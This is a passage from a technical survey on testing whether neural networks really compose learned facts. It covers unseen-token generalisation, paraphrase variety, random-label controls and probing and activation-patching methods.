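Some researchers deliberately test on tokens that never appear in training. This makes sense only if the input contains everything the model needs to know about them. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) uses such tasks. In one, a short program sets one variable to 1 and another to −1, then prints one of them, and the model has to predict the printed number. The variable names in the test programs are all new, but the answer depends only on which names match.

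They proved that a transformer can learn such tasks from enough varied data. With high probability, its error on new names is at most

C√(ln(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is a small allowed probability of failure, and C is a constant that depends on the task and the model. 1/ρ is the probability that the most common name appears in an example, so ρ is large when many names appear about equally often in the data. More examples with the same few names reduce only the first term. The proof covers a very wide one-layer transformer in which only the final layer is trained, but fully trained two-layer transformers also improved on new names with more data.

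Standard feed-forward networks, which have no attention, cannot do this. The proof uses the same symmetry that makes renaming pointless. Training treats all unseen tokens alike, so the network's output, averaged over random starting weights, is the same for every string of unseen tokens. The network therefore cannot tell whether two unseen symbols match. A transformer can, because attention compares tokens within the input.

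The positive result applies when the answer is a number. When the answer was an unseen token, transformers with large embeddings failed even at copying a single symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues fixed this in their simplified setting by adding one trainable parameter to each attention head, which made it easier to pass a token's embedding straight to the output.

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found that this kind of change is not enough when several symbols are new. Whenever the model predicts a token in training, it learns to make the unused tokens less likely, which pushes their output weights in the same direction. Weight decay also shrinks the differences between them. For ordinary gradient descent, the distance between two unused tokens' weights after a training step is at most the previous distance multiplied by

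1 − ηλ + ηr²p

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay strength, r is the maximum length of the activations that feed the output step, and p is the highest probability the model gives to either unused token. The weights move closer together whenever r²p is less than λ, which happens once the model has learned that these tokens never come next. Lazić and colleagues also saw the weights become similar, even without weight decay, when they used AdamW, a more common training method that the proof does not cover.

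They tested this on logic problems like those in SimpleLogic, using ten-layer transformers that wrote out their reasoning. An ordinary transformer did well with familiar symbols but failed when even one was new. It had learned never to write the new symbol, so it skipped it or wrote a familiar one instead. An attention mechanism for copying helped when only one symbol was new, though only the model trained with 9,600 different symbols kept this ability throughout training. When every symbol was new, the copying mechanism alone failed no matter how many different symbols the model had trained with.

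The models did generalise when the researchers froze the embeddings at their random starting values, which kept the unused tokens distinct. Resetting the embeddings every 100 steps also worked, given enough variety in the symbols or the copying mechanism. So the earlier failures were at least partly due to the embeddings, and failing on unseen tokens is poor evidence that a model has not learned a rule.

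The problem also affects larger models. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the one-billion-parameter version, the average cosine similarity between these tokens' embeddings was 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens (1 would mean all pointed in the same direction). When Lazić and colleagues trained that model further on logic problems, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the reserved tokens as symbols, but fewer than 500 with letters or adjectives.

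In the running example, the experimenter should therefore use withheld forms only in the inputs and make sure every answer token has appeared as an answer in training.

### Stating facts in several ways

The experimenter can list every form when the forms are tokens. In ordinary language, a fact can also vary in its wording and its position in the text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested both using made-up biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography had six sentences, with details such as birth date, university and employer. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters from scratch on the biographies, then trained it further on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

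| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences in a new random order | 4.4% |
| Five, in different wordings but the same order | 41% |
| Five, in the same wording but different orders | 70% |
| Five, in different wordings and orders | 96.6% |

When trained on one biography per person, the model could recite the text almost perfectly but could rarely answer questions about it. A model with 682 million parameters did no better, even after 1,350 passes through the data. Varying the order helped more than varying the wording. The researchers used probes to find out why.

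The probes predicted each detail from the model's activations at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, they could almost never predict the employer until just before the text stated it, when accuracy jumped from about 2% to 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to the combination of details such as birth date and university, instead of to the person's name. A question that gives only the name doesn't provide that combination. With five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the probes could predict all six details almost perfectly right after the name.

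A toy task can have the same problem if related facts always appear in the same order. Variety can solve it, but so can mixing questions into training from the start. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this with questions about half of the people, accuracy on the other half was 86.6% even with one biography each. They also found that giving some people several biographies improved the answers about people who had only one. Extra forms for some concepts may therefore help single-form concepts in the same model, so an experimenter who wants to measure the effect of extra forms should train a separate model without them.

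Allen-Zhu and Li later obtained similar results with 20 million people and models of up to a billion parameters, but recalling a fact to answer a question is still only a single step.

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, tested two-step reasoning. They invented 20 countries, gave each one a capital city, and made each city famous for an animal. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 3 8B, a pretrained model with eight billion parameters, on these facts in one of two styles. The direct style stated each fact in ten wordings. The indirect style left the link between the two names to be inferred. For example, a passage might say that Paris is red, London is blue and Rome is green, and then that the capital of France is red.

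| Test | Direct statements | Indirect statements |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Two-step questions | 38.8% | 92.5% |

After training on direct statements, the model considered a city about equally likely to follow "the capital is" and "the capital is not". It had learned that the names go together, but had largely ignored what the sentence said about them. Ten wordings did not prevent this, because the names still occurred together in all ten. (The two-hop fine-tuning experiments in a later section use 30 paraphrases per fact.)

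Zhang, Li and Wu attribute the difference between the styles to this co-occurrence. But the indirect style also gives the model practice at combining two steps, which may account for some of the improvement on two-step questions. To predict the colour of France's capital, the model has to recall the capital and then look up its colour in the passage.

A second experiment avoids this problem by using only direct statements. After fine-tuning, Zhang, Li and Wu reset the upper two-thirds of the model's layers to their pretrained values and trained it again on the same text. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. This supports their view that the easy association had been blocking further learning, although the improvement was much smaller. They did not test models trained from scratch, which have no earlier knowledge of what "capital" or "not" means.

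*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) gave each word two tokens, one for the thing in the environment and one for its name in speech, and measured how much the environment token helped a model predict the name. Early in training, the models seemed to rely on how often the two tokens had occurred together, but co-occurrence didn't explain their later improvement. Testing at several points in training could therefore reveal an association that the model later stops using.

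### Forms that never mix

In the running example, a single string can contain any mixture of forms. An experimenter could instead create five "languages" and write each string entirely in one of them. That would give only five versions of each query, or 10,000 strings in total. If the answers also had different tokens in each language, a model could learn the same task five times without connecting the copies.

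Chawla and colleagues trained one model on both Othello and Iago, and it played each game about as well as a model trained on that game alone. They used probes to find the directions in the model's activations that represented the board state. The directions for the two games had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, no higher than chance. The best possible rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random probes. When they gave the model Othello moves and rotated its activations partway through, it predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly.

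They conclude that the model learned one abstract structure that doesn't depend on the tokens. The rotation shows that the two representations have the same shape, but a model that had learned the game twice, in separate directions, could produce the same result. The low similarity before rotation makes it hard to claim that the model treats matching tokens as the same concept.

Shared tokens seem to make the representations more similar. *mOthello* (2024) trained models on pairs of Othello languages and varied how many tokens each pair shared. The more tokens they shared, the better a probe trained on one language could read the board in the other, and four shared tokens were enough for nearly perfect results. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) instead varied the proportion of facts stated in both of its two synthetic languages, which used different words around the same names and dates.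 In the running example, mixing the forms within strings provides plenty of overlap.

### New meanings in every sequence

The most drastic approach is to reassign every token's meaning in each new sequence. The model then can't memorize what a token means and has to infer it from the input.

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) did this with groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. For example, the hours on a clock form a group under addition. Each sequence listed up to 200 facts such as "kb = i", written with 16 tokens that stood for different elements in each sequence. A four-layer transformer was trained from scratch to predict the last token of each fact.

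The model became almost perfect at this, but it could answer many of the questions by copying. By the end of a 200-fact sequence, about 90% of the questions had already appeared with their answers, compared with 45% for a 50-fact sequence. Todd and colleagues therefore also tested questions for which the sequence contained neither the same fact nor its mirror image ("bk" for "kb"). Given enough facts, the model was still nearly perfect, so it had learned more than copying.

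To find out what else the model had learned, they wrote ordinary programs for five possible strategies and ran them in turn, giving each program only the questions the earlier ones couldn't answer. On questions without a copy or a mirror image, averaged over sequences of different lengths, recognising the element that leaves others unchanged (as 0 does in addition) solved 28.7%. Elimination solved another 39.1%, and chaining facts together another 16.9%. Together the three solved 84.7%, slightly less than the model's 87.3%.

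These figures show what each strategy could solve, but not which ones the model used. For that, the researchers built separate tests that each provided the facts for one strategy:

| Strategy | 50 facts | 100 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the same fact | 100% | 100% |
| Copying the mirror image | 98% | 99% |
| Recognising the element that changes nothing | 99% | 100% |
| Elimination | 97% | 92% |
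| Chaining facts | 60.2% | 56.5% |

The model was worst at chaining, the only one of these strategies that requires composition. Its high overall score hid this weakness, even though no token had a fixed meaning.

In the running example, Gu and colleagues' networks showed no sign of using elimination to fill in random grids, but this transformer learned a version of it. In a group, as in a permutation, different inputs give different results, so if the sequence shows that "xb" is g, then "xy" can't be g. Experiments on the model's activations also supported this explanation. A small transformer can therefore learn elimination as a shortcut, at least when its input contains all the relevant facts.

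Reassigning meanings in the running example would change the task from combining stored facts to finding and combining facts in the input. The model could no longer memorise the atomic facts, so every sequence would have to include them. Listing all 200 would take at least 600 tokens. The experimenter could list just the two relevant facts and a few distracting ones, but the model might then guess among the ends of the chains, as Guo and colleagues' model did early in training.

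## Training on random labels as a control

A random-label control keeps the questions but assigns their answers at random, so the intended rule no longer produces them. If a model trained this way still does well on test items, the rule can't be the reason, and whatever shortcut the model uses may also explain a good score on the real task.

### What the experimenter can randomise

"Random labels" can mean several things, because the experimenter in the running example could break the link between queries and answers in at least four places.

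| What the experimenter randomises | What stays the same | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to each training item, drawn separately | The inputs | High training accuracy shows that the model can memorise that many items. Test accuracy above chance suggests that answers have leaked into the test |
| One answer for each token, such as Q for every query that ends in f7 | The inputs, and the fact that a token always goes with the same answer | High test accuracy shows how well the model can learn a plain association |
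| The names of the composed tasks, so that "f3 f7" always means, say, f2 and then f9 | The answer tables and the set of names | An unchanged score shows that the model doesn't read the name as two operations |
| The whole answer table for each pair of operations | The atomic facts, the inputs and the frequency of every answer | Test accuracy shows what the model can achieve without combining facts |

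In each case, each item keeps the same random answer throughout training. If the experimenter drew new answers on every pass through the data, there would be nothing to memorise and training accuracy would stay at about 5%.

Researchers use one-answer-per-token labels mainly to check probes, which the next section covers. They can also train on the real answers and shuffle them only for scoring, as a two-hop study in a later section does.

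### Networks can memorise noise

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. A network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training images, as it did with the true labels, although they had expected training to fail or slow down a lot. On new images, it scored about 86% after training on true labels and 10%, or chance, after training on random ones.

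Training on random labels took only slightly longer than on the true ones, and the researchers didn't have to adjust any settings. A larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on more than a million ImageNet images with random labels from 1,000 classes. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and accuracy on new images fell steadily as the random share grew. So a network can learn a real pattern and memorise exceptions to it at the same time.

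Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorising doesn't take a large network. For any n different inputs of d numbers each, a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any chosen set of n outputs. In the running example, holding out 20 pairs leaves 1,600 composed queries for training. Each query can be written as 40 numbers, one for each token that can occur in each position, so 3,240 weights would be enough. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments suggest that such weights are easy to find by training larger networks.

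In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why this result is a problem for classical learning theory. The theory guarantees that training accuracy is a good guide to accuracy on new data if the learning procedure can produce only a limited variety of functions. Large networks can represent an enormous variety, and the random-label result is evidence that training can reach more than a small part of it, since a small part could not have fitted the labels. The theory is still correct, because a network can do well on new data without a guarantee, but it doesn't explain why networks trained on real labels do so well. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the popular answer, that training tends to produce simple functions, still lacks a proof linking that kind of simplicity to accuracy on new data.

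On a toy task, 100% training accuracy is not evidence that a model learned the intended rule, because the same model might also have reached 100% on random labels, where there is no rule to learn.

### A random version of the running example

To build the control, the experimenter draws a new random permutation of the 20 items for each of the 100 pairs of operations and uses it in place of g(f(x)). The atomic facts don't change, so f3 still sends C to M and f7 still sends M to H. But the answer to "C f3 f7" might now be Q instead of H.

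Almost everything else stays the same, including the numbers of facts and queries and how often each item is the answer, both within a pair and for any given last operation. The experimenter also keeps the same model, training settings and test split.

The table compares two splits from an earlier section, each with 400 test queries. One holds out four starting items for every pair, and the other holds out 20 whole pairs.

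| What the model does | Four items per pair: real / random | Whole pairs: real / random |
|---|---|---|
| Memorises a list and guesses | 5% / 5% | 5% / 5% |
| Eliminates answers already used for the pair | 25% / 25% | 5% / 5% |
| Looks up the bridge value but ignores the last operation | 22% / 5% | 22% / 5% |
| Swaps beginnings that lead to the same place | 100% / 5% | 100% / 5% |
| Follows the intended rule | 100% / 5% | 100% / 5% |

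A model that relies on elimination scores the same on the real and random tasks, so the control can detect it. If a model gets 27% on the real task with four items missing per pair, and an otherwise identical model gets 25% on the random task, composition can account for at most two points. Claims about composition should therefore rest on the difference between the two scores, not on how far the real-task score is from chance.

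Even the difference in accuracy between a model trained on real labels and one trained on random labels can overstate how well the first has learned the task. A model that looks up the bridge value and then answers with the item that value most often leads to scores 17 points above its random-label counterpart without using the last operation. Random labels remove the whole link between facts and answers, including the part this shortcut depends on, so the experimenter still needs the partial-input baseline to detect it.

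Swapping also passes this control, because it works only when "C f3" and "D f5" give the same answers after the same second operation, and in the random version they almost never do. A difference of 95 points therefore shows that the model uses some regularity across the pairs, but not that the regularity came from the atomic facts.

In a milder control, the experimenter draws ten new permutations, h1 to h10, and uses them only in the composed queries, so that the answer to "C f3 f7" is h7(h3(C)). The composed queries are still consistent with one another, and a perfect swapper would still score 100% on held-out pairs, but the atomic facts no longer help. If a model does just as well on this version as on the real one, its score is no evidence that it uses the atomic facts. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the atomic facts may have helped in the real version or interfered in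 the control, where they conflict with the composed queries.

### Making the comparison fair

The random version is harder to learn because the model has to store more information. Specifying one permutation of 20 items takes log₂(20!), or about 61 bits. With 80 pairs in training, a model that follows the rule needs to store only the ten permutations for the operations, or about 610 bits. In the random version, it also needs to store a separate permutation for each of the 80 pairs, which brings the total to about 5,500 bits. That is still very little for a model with two million parameters, but the random version will probably take more training.

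If the experimenter stops both runs after the same number of steps, the model trained on random labels may have learned only part of its data. Its test score would then be low because a model can't eliminate answers it hasn't learned. The comparison is therefore not very informative unless both models reach the same training accuracy. It is best to check this separately for atomic facts and composed queries, because the facts are only 200 of the 1,800 training items and a high overall score could hide a failure on them.

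Equal training accuracy may not be enough either. In Tian and colleagues' addition experiments, accuracy on new sums improved long after the model had memorised the training sums. If the real run continues for 50,000 steps after reaching full training accuracy, the random-label run should too.

Sometimes the model fails to fit the random labels. Zhang and colleagues found that AlexNet, an older image network, fitted random labels without weight decay but failed to converge with it, although it learned the true labels either way. Weight decay is common in experiments on small transformers, so the same failure could easily happen in a toy task. The experimenter can then look for a training setting, or a larger model, that allows both the true and the random labels to be fitted. Turning weight decay off only for the control would spoil the comparison, because the two runs would then differ in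 more than their labels.

The random answers also have to preserve the patterns that shortcuts use. If each query's answer were drawn independently, which is the simplest approach, some answers would by chance occur several times for the same pair. The most common answer for "f3 f7" would appear about three times in 20 on average, which would raise the best possible score with the starting item hidden from 5% to about 16%.

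More seriously, elimination stops working when the random answers are drawn independently, because an answer that has already occurred for a pair can occur again. Elimination then scores 5% on the test queries. Suppose the model trained on the real labels uses only elimination. It scores 25% on the real task, the model trained on random labels scores 5%, and the experimenter wrongly attributes the 20-point difference to composition.

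Shuffling the existing answers instead of drawing new ones keeps their overall frequencies. Gawin (2025) did this in *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* with labels for the relation between two concepts. This is enough for many tasks, but shuffling all 2,000 answers in the running example would still leave repeats within a pair, so the experimenter has to draw a whole permutation for each pair.

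Finally, one random run is weak evidence. Guessing on 400 queries from held-out pairs gives 5% accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and results also vary between seeds. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as a variant of the randomisation test in statistics, which suggests drawing 19 random sets of answers and training a model on each. If the real answers were no easier to generalise from than the random ones, the model trained on them would be equally likely to take any rank among the 20, so it would have the highest held-out accuracy only 1 time in 20.

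### Shuffled task names

Liška and colleagues trained recurrent networks on chained lookup tables and used random controls on a large scale. Each network read a two-letter code for a composed task and a string of three bits, then wrote the intermediate string and the final one. Results were similar when the networks wrote only the final string. They tested the networks on the two strings withheld from each composition.

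In one control, they changed the codes in the training queries so that a code no longer had any consistent relation to the operations. A network could still learn which answers were common for a given input string, but not which operations to apply. The 1,000 control networks averaged 4.6% on the withheld strings, compared with 19.6% for the 50,000 networks trained on the real task. No control network came close to the best of the others. (A simpler baseline, which writes six random bits, appears in their results as 0.01%. The true rate is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, so the figure is probably a proportion.)

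This result is good evidence that the networks were not just exploiting common answers, but inconsistent codes also make elimination impossible, because a network that can't identify the composition can't rule out the answers that composition has already used. Elimination would score about 50% here, so it could account for some or all of the gap between the averages, though not for the few networks that got more than 80% right. A fairer control would have given each code its own random permutation and kept it fixed throughout training.

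In the other, more revealing control, Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 networks with codes that were consistent but shuffled, so that "db", for example, always stood for operation a followed by operation h. If the successful networks had been processing each code as two instructions, shuffling the codes should have lowered scores sharply, but the distribution of scores hardly changed. The networks must have treated each code as an arbitrary name for a composed task, even when its letters did identify the operations to apply.

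Liška and colleagues suggest that the networks worked out their own version of the lookup tables from the composed tasks, which would let them fill in missing answers without reading the code. Six of the eight answers for a code are usually enough to identify the two tables it uses, and the network can then apply those tables to the missing strings.

Two further results fit this explanation. When the researchers left out the atomic tasks, 5.55% of 7,000 networks scored above 90%, compared with 0.75% in the main experiment. So the networks didn't need the atomic facts, and learning them first may have made success less likely. When they held out whole compositions, the networks did not generalise well, as we would expect if each code was just a name.

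Liška and colleagues call this a weaker form of composition. The networks combined tables, but not the ones they had learned as atomic tasks, and not by following the instructions in the query. An experimenter who had only the real scores and the inconsistent-code control could easily have missed this.

The same test would be easy to apply to the running example, with four starting items held out per pair. If the score stays high when "f3 f7" always means f2 and then f9, the model isn't using the individual names to identify the functions. With shuffled names, any model should score only about 5% on held-out pairs, because the training data doesn't show what an unfamiliar name stands for.

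### Arbitrary links that carry over

Randomising a link can replace it with a new consistent link instead of noise. A model can learn the new link and extend it to new cases, and the result can look like reasoning.

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2025) studied this with "out-of-context reasoning", in which a model draws a conclusion from facts it learned separately in training. Suppose a language model learns that several people live in Paris and speak French, and then that Raul lives in Paris. If it correctly predicts that Raul speaks French, it appears to have made a two-step inference from Raul to Paris to French.

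The researchers fine-tuned five language models of seven to nine billion parameters on sentences about 100 invented people, divided into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared a fact, such as a home city, and an "implication", such as a language. The training data stated both for four people in each group, but only the fact for the other 16. The models were then tested on predicting the implication for those 16.

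Some links were true, such as Paris and French, and others were arbitrary. In one version, everyone born in Brazil programmed in Assembly, and in another the researchers reassigned the languages so that every city had the wrong one. They measured the rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 means the model ranked it most likely. A model that put the five answers of the right type first, in random order, would average 2.

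| Link | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 | 4.55 |
| Country and programming language | 0.15 | 3.63 |
| Profession and disliked colour | 0.82 | 1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.17 | 1.28 |

The models carried over most of the arbitrary links, though less reliably than the true ones. Of the 20 results for arbitrary links, 17 had a test rank better than 2, some only slightly. Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and link and reported the one with the best test rank, so the results somewhat overstate how well the models did. They found the same tendency with real people's names and randomly paired birthplaces and sports.

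The researchers describe the arbitrary predictions as hallucination. This seems a little harsh, because everyone from Brazil whose programming language appeared in the training data did use Assembly, so a learner with no other knowledge would have equally good grounds for both kinds of prediction. But the result does undermine the Paris example as evidence that the model uses what it knows about France. The model could predict that Raul speaks French merely because French appeared with Paris in the fine-tuning data. The better scores for true links suggest that earlier knowledge helped, as the researchers also believe, but measuring how much it helped requires comparing true links with arbitrary ones.

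They then reproduced the effect in a transformer with a single attention layer. The data had 80 subjects and 20 pairs of a fact and an implication, so four subjects shared each pair. The training set included both the fact and the implication for one of the four, and only the fact for the other three. The model learned all the training items and predicted the missing implications almost perfectly.

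This is surprising because transformers generally need at least two attention layers to follow two links in turn. But the model could avoid following the links by treating subjects with the same fact alike, which resembles the swapping strategy from an earlier section.

Whether it did so depended on the design of the attention layer. In a standard layer, one matrix (the value matrix) extracts information from each token and another (the output matrix) turns it into a contribution to the answer. Huang and colleagues compared this with a layer that used a single matrix for both steps. Both designs can represent the same functions, and both fitted the training data, but the single-matrix model failed completely on the missing implications.

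Their explanation is that many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and the number of matrices affects which one training favours. With a single matrix, training favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. The entries that link a test subject to the possible implications do not affect the fit to the training data, so the sum is smallest when they are all zero. With two matrices, training favours a solution with a small "nuclear norm", the sum of the singular values of the matrices' product. This norm is small when a few patterns account for the whole product. Reusing one pattern for all the subjects who share a fact therefore gives a smaller norm than giving each subject its own, and the reused pattern includes the implication.

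They prove this by looking at the margin, which is how much higher the model scores the right answer than a wrong one. If the solution is scaled so that every training item has a margin of at least 1, the margin on a missing implication is at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

Here m_train is the number of subjects per group with both statements in training, and m_test is the number with only the fact. In the one-layer task, these are 1 and 3, so the margin is at least 0.58. With a single matrix, the margin over any other implication is exactly 0. The proof assumes that the model always gives the subject and the relation equal attention. With trainable attention, the single-matrix model provably never gives the right implication a probability above 1 in 20.

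The formula does not depend on whether the link makes sense, and one complete example per group is enough for a positive margin. So a toy task in which one attribute always goes with another can produce confident and correct "inferences" with very little training. To rule this out, an experimenter can give each subject its own random implication. Nothing learned about one subject should then carry over to another, and a score above chance would suggest a leak.

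### Does fitting noise mean that the real task was memorised?

A model that fits random labels had the capacity to memorise the real task, but it may not have done so. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) made this point in reply to Zhang and colleagues in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, and showed that networks learn real data and noise in different ways.

In one experiment, a network was trained 100 times, each time from a different starting point and for a single pass through the data. With real images of digits, the network got some images right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. This makes sense if the network learns common patterns first, because some real images fit those patterns better than others.

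They also measured how long networks took to reach 100% training accuracy. Adding examples increased this time much more when the images were noise, because each new noise image has to be memorised, while a new real image is partly redundant. Smaller networks also coped better with real data than with noise. The right amount of regularisation, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, made noise harder to memorise without hurting accuracy on real images.

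An experimenter could try the same comparison on the running example by training with 20, 40 and 80 pairs of operations. A model that follows the rule has ten permutations to learn however many pairs there are, while in the random version the number rises from 30 to 50 to 90. If learning time grows as fast with the number of pairs in the real version as in the random one, the model is probably memorising both. If it hardly grows in the real version, the model is using some regularity, which could be either the rule or swapping.

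The experimenter could also shrink the model until it can no longer fit the random labels. If the smaller model still fits the real labels, it can't be storing a separate table for every pair. But it might have found another compact shortcut, so this result doesn't prove that the model is reasoning.

In *Mode Dynamics*, Honarvar (2026) looked for a difference in how the parameters move during training, using transformers with one to three layers and 13,000 to 39,000 parameters. The models were trained on three tasks. In copying, the answer was the last ordinary token in the input. In induction, the last token had also appeared earlier, and the answer was the token that followed it there. In the third task, every sequence had a fixed random label. All 675 models reached 100% training accuracy.

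Honarvar broke each model's training down into "modes", which are directions in which many parameters change together, and measured how much each mode contributed to changes in the output. If mode k accounts for a share ρ_k, then

participation ratio = 1 / Σ_k ρ_k²

This measure equals n when n modes contribute equally. Halfway through training, it averaged 3.8 for copying, 11.0 for induction and 13.0 for random labels. So models with identical training accuracy had learned in different ways, and memorising involved the most modes.

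The gap between induction and random labels is small, though, with standard deviations of 3.9 and 3.2. We couldn't tell from the participation ratio alone whether a particular model had learned a rule or memorised its answers. This part of the study also had no test set, and each model trained on only 30 to 240 sequences, so some of the induction models may have memorised their answers too. In a separate experiment with 864 training sequences, a one-layer model reached about 99% on 216 new ones, so models of this size can learn induction properly. It would be useful to know whether the participation ratio falls when they do.

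*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that image networks trained on random labels still learn properties of the images. This learning can speed up later training on real labels, or slow it down if the later layers have become too specialised. The run on real labels should therefore start from fresh weights, not the control's.

In the running example, the control model also learns every atomic fact. After reading "C f3", it must be able to output M, because the query might end there. Its activations at f3 are the same when f7 follows, since no position can attend to later tokens. The bridge value M is therefore present while the model answers "C f3 f7", even though the random answer to that query does not depend on M.

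## Checking inside the model whether the intermediate step is used

To find out whether a model uses the bridge value, the experimenter has to change that value inside the model and check whether the answer changes as the rule predicts. Finding the value among the model's activations isn't enough, because a model trained on random labels computes M but doesn't use it. A high score on the real task isn't enough either, because a model that combines f3 and f7 into one table can do just as well on every test described so far.

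Models trained on the same task sometimes learn different methods. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to work out the order of a few objects after a series of permutations. Some models combined neighbouring permutations into larger and larger blocks, as in the exact shortcuts that Liu and colleagues studied. Others first worked out whether an odd or even number of swaps would produce the final order, then combined blocks to work out the rest. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance and sometimes affected its accuracy on long sequences. No model seemed to apply the permutations one at a time.

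Before looking inside the models, the researchers worked out how many intermediate states should be readable at each layer under each method. Suppose a chain has eight operations, and the experimenter tries to read the state after each one from the activations. If the model works step by step, two of the eight states should be readable at layer 2 and three at layer 3. If it combines blocks, four should be readable at layer 2 and all eight at layer 3. It is good to make such predictions first because it is easy to invent an explanation for almost any pattern of activations afterwards.

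### Reading out the bridge value

The simplest tool is the logit lens, which Guo and colleagues used on their three-layer model. It multiplies the activation h at some layer and position by W, the matrix in the model's output step:

scores = W h

If M gets the highest score, the experimenter has read out the bridge value without training anything. But W is suited to the last layer's activations, and earlier layers may store the same information in another form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes a variant called the tuned lens, which first applies a trained correction for each layer. The correction is trained to match the model's final prediction, which is H at the last token of "C f3 f7", so it may skip over M. The survey reports that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the plain logit lens does.

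A probe can detect information in other forms. The experimenter runs the model on many composed queries, saves the activations at one layer and position, and labels each with its bridge value. They then train a small classifier, the probe, on some of these examples and test it on the rest. Chance accuracy is 5%, the same as for the answers.

Probing at the last token is more informative than probing at the second, where M is present even in the random-label control. The operation f7 first appears at the last token, and a model that follows the rule normally has to bring M there. But even at the last token, a flexible probe might compute M itself. If the activation encodes C and f3, the probe can learn the 200 atomic facts from its own training labels. It can also infer M from the answer H, since M is the only item that f7 maps to H. A model that had memorised H could then appear to have computed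 M.

### Changing it and checking the new answer

Activation patching avoids this problem because it tests what the model does with an activation. Suppose f4 sends K to D, and f7 sends D to R. The experimenter runs "K f4 f2" and saves the activation at f4 in one layer. They then run "C f3 f7" and replace the activation at f3 in the same layer with the saved one. A model that applies f7 to the bridge value should now answer R instead of its original answer, H. The experimenter repeats this for every layer and for many pairs of queries.

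The new answer is informative even when it isn't R. Suppose f4 sends C to J and f7 sends J to E. If the model combines the operations before looking up the starting item, it may take f4 from the patched position and C from the first position, and answer E.

| How the model answers "C f3 f7" | M at the last token | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Applies f3, then f7 | Expected before H appears | R, until the layer where the model has already read M |
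| Combines f3 and f7, then looks up C | Not needed | E in early layers, H in later ones |
| Has memorised the whole query | Not needed | No consistent new answer |
| Answers H whenever the last token is f7 | Not needed | H |

The third row depends on the choice of queries. If "K f4 f7" had been in training, a memorising model might have stored its answer under the beginning "K f4", and the patch would make it answer R. In the split from an earlier section, "f4 f7" is a held-out pair, so the model has no stored answer for "K f4 f7". A model that swaps equivalent beginnings would still answer R. To rule that out, "K f4" should also be one of the isolated facts.

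Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, used this strict test on a small GPT-2 model, counting a patch as successful only if the model gave the exact answer implied by the new bridge value. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) reports a "flip rate", the share of patches that change the answer at all. This measure is reasonable for comparing which parts of a model affect its output, but a high flip rate is weak evidence that the model follows a rule. If a patch made the model pick one of 20 items uniformly at random, the flip rate would be 95%, but the answer would be R only 5% of the time.

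Patches that shouldn't produce R are also useful. *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning* (2026), which studies how a transformer chooses between solution methods, includes patches from random runs and from runs that used the same method. In the running example, f5 sends D to M, so the experimenter can patch from "D f5 f2" into "C f3 f7". A model that uses the bridge value should still answer H, because the patch replaces M with the same value. If the answer changes, the patch must have carried something else that affects it, such as the identity of the first operation.

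Sometimes a patch moves the model towards R without quite changing its answer. Li, Guo and Andreas measure such partial effects with the normalised logit difference. Let d be the log-probability of R minus that of H. Then

effect = (d after the patch − d in "C f3 f7") / (d in "K f4 f7" − d in "C f3 f7")

If d is −6 for the ordinary query "C f3 f7", +6 for "K f4 f7" and +3 after the patch, the effect is 9/12, or 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change d, and 1 means it fully reproduced the other query's preference for R.

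### How much did the probe learn by itself?

Probes are still useful for finding promising layers and positions to patch. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes using random labels to check how far to trust them. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

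| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

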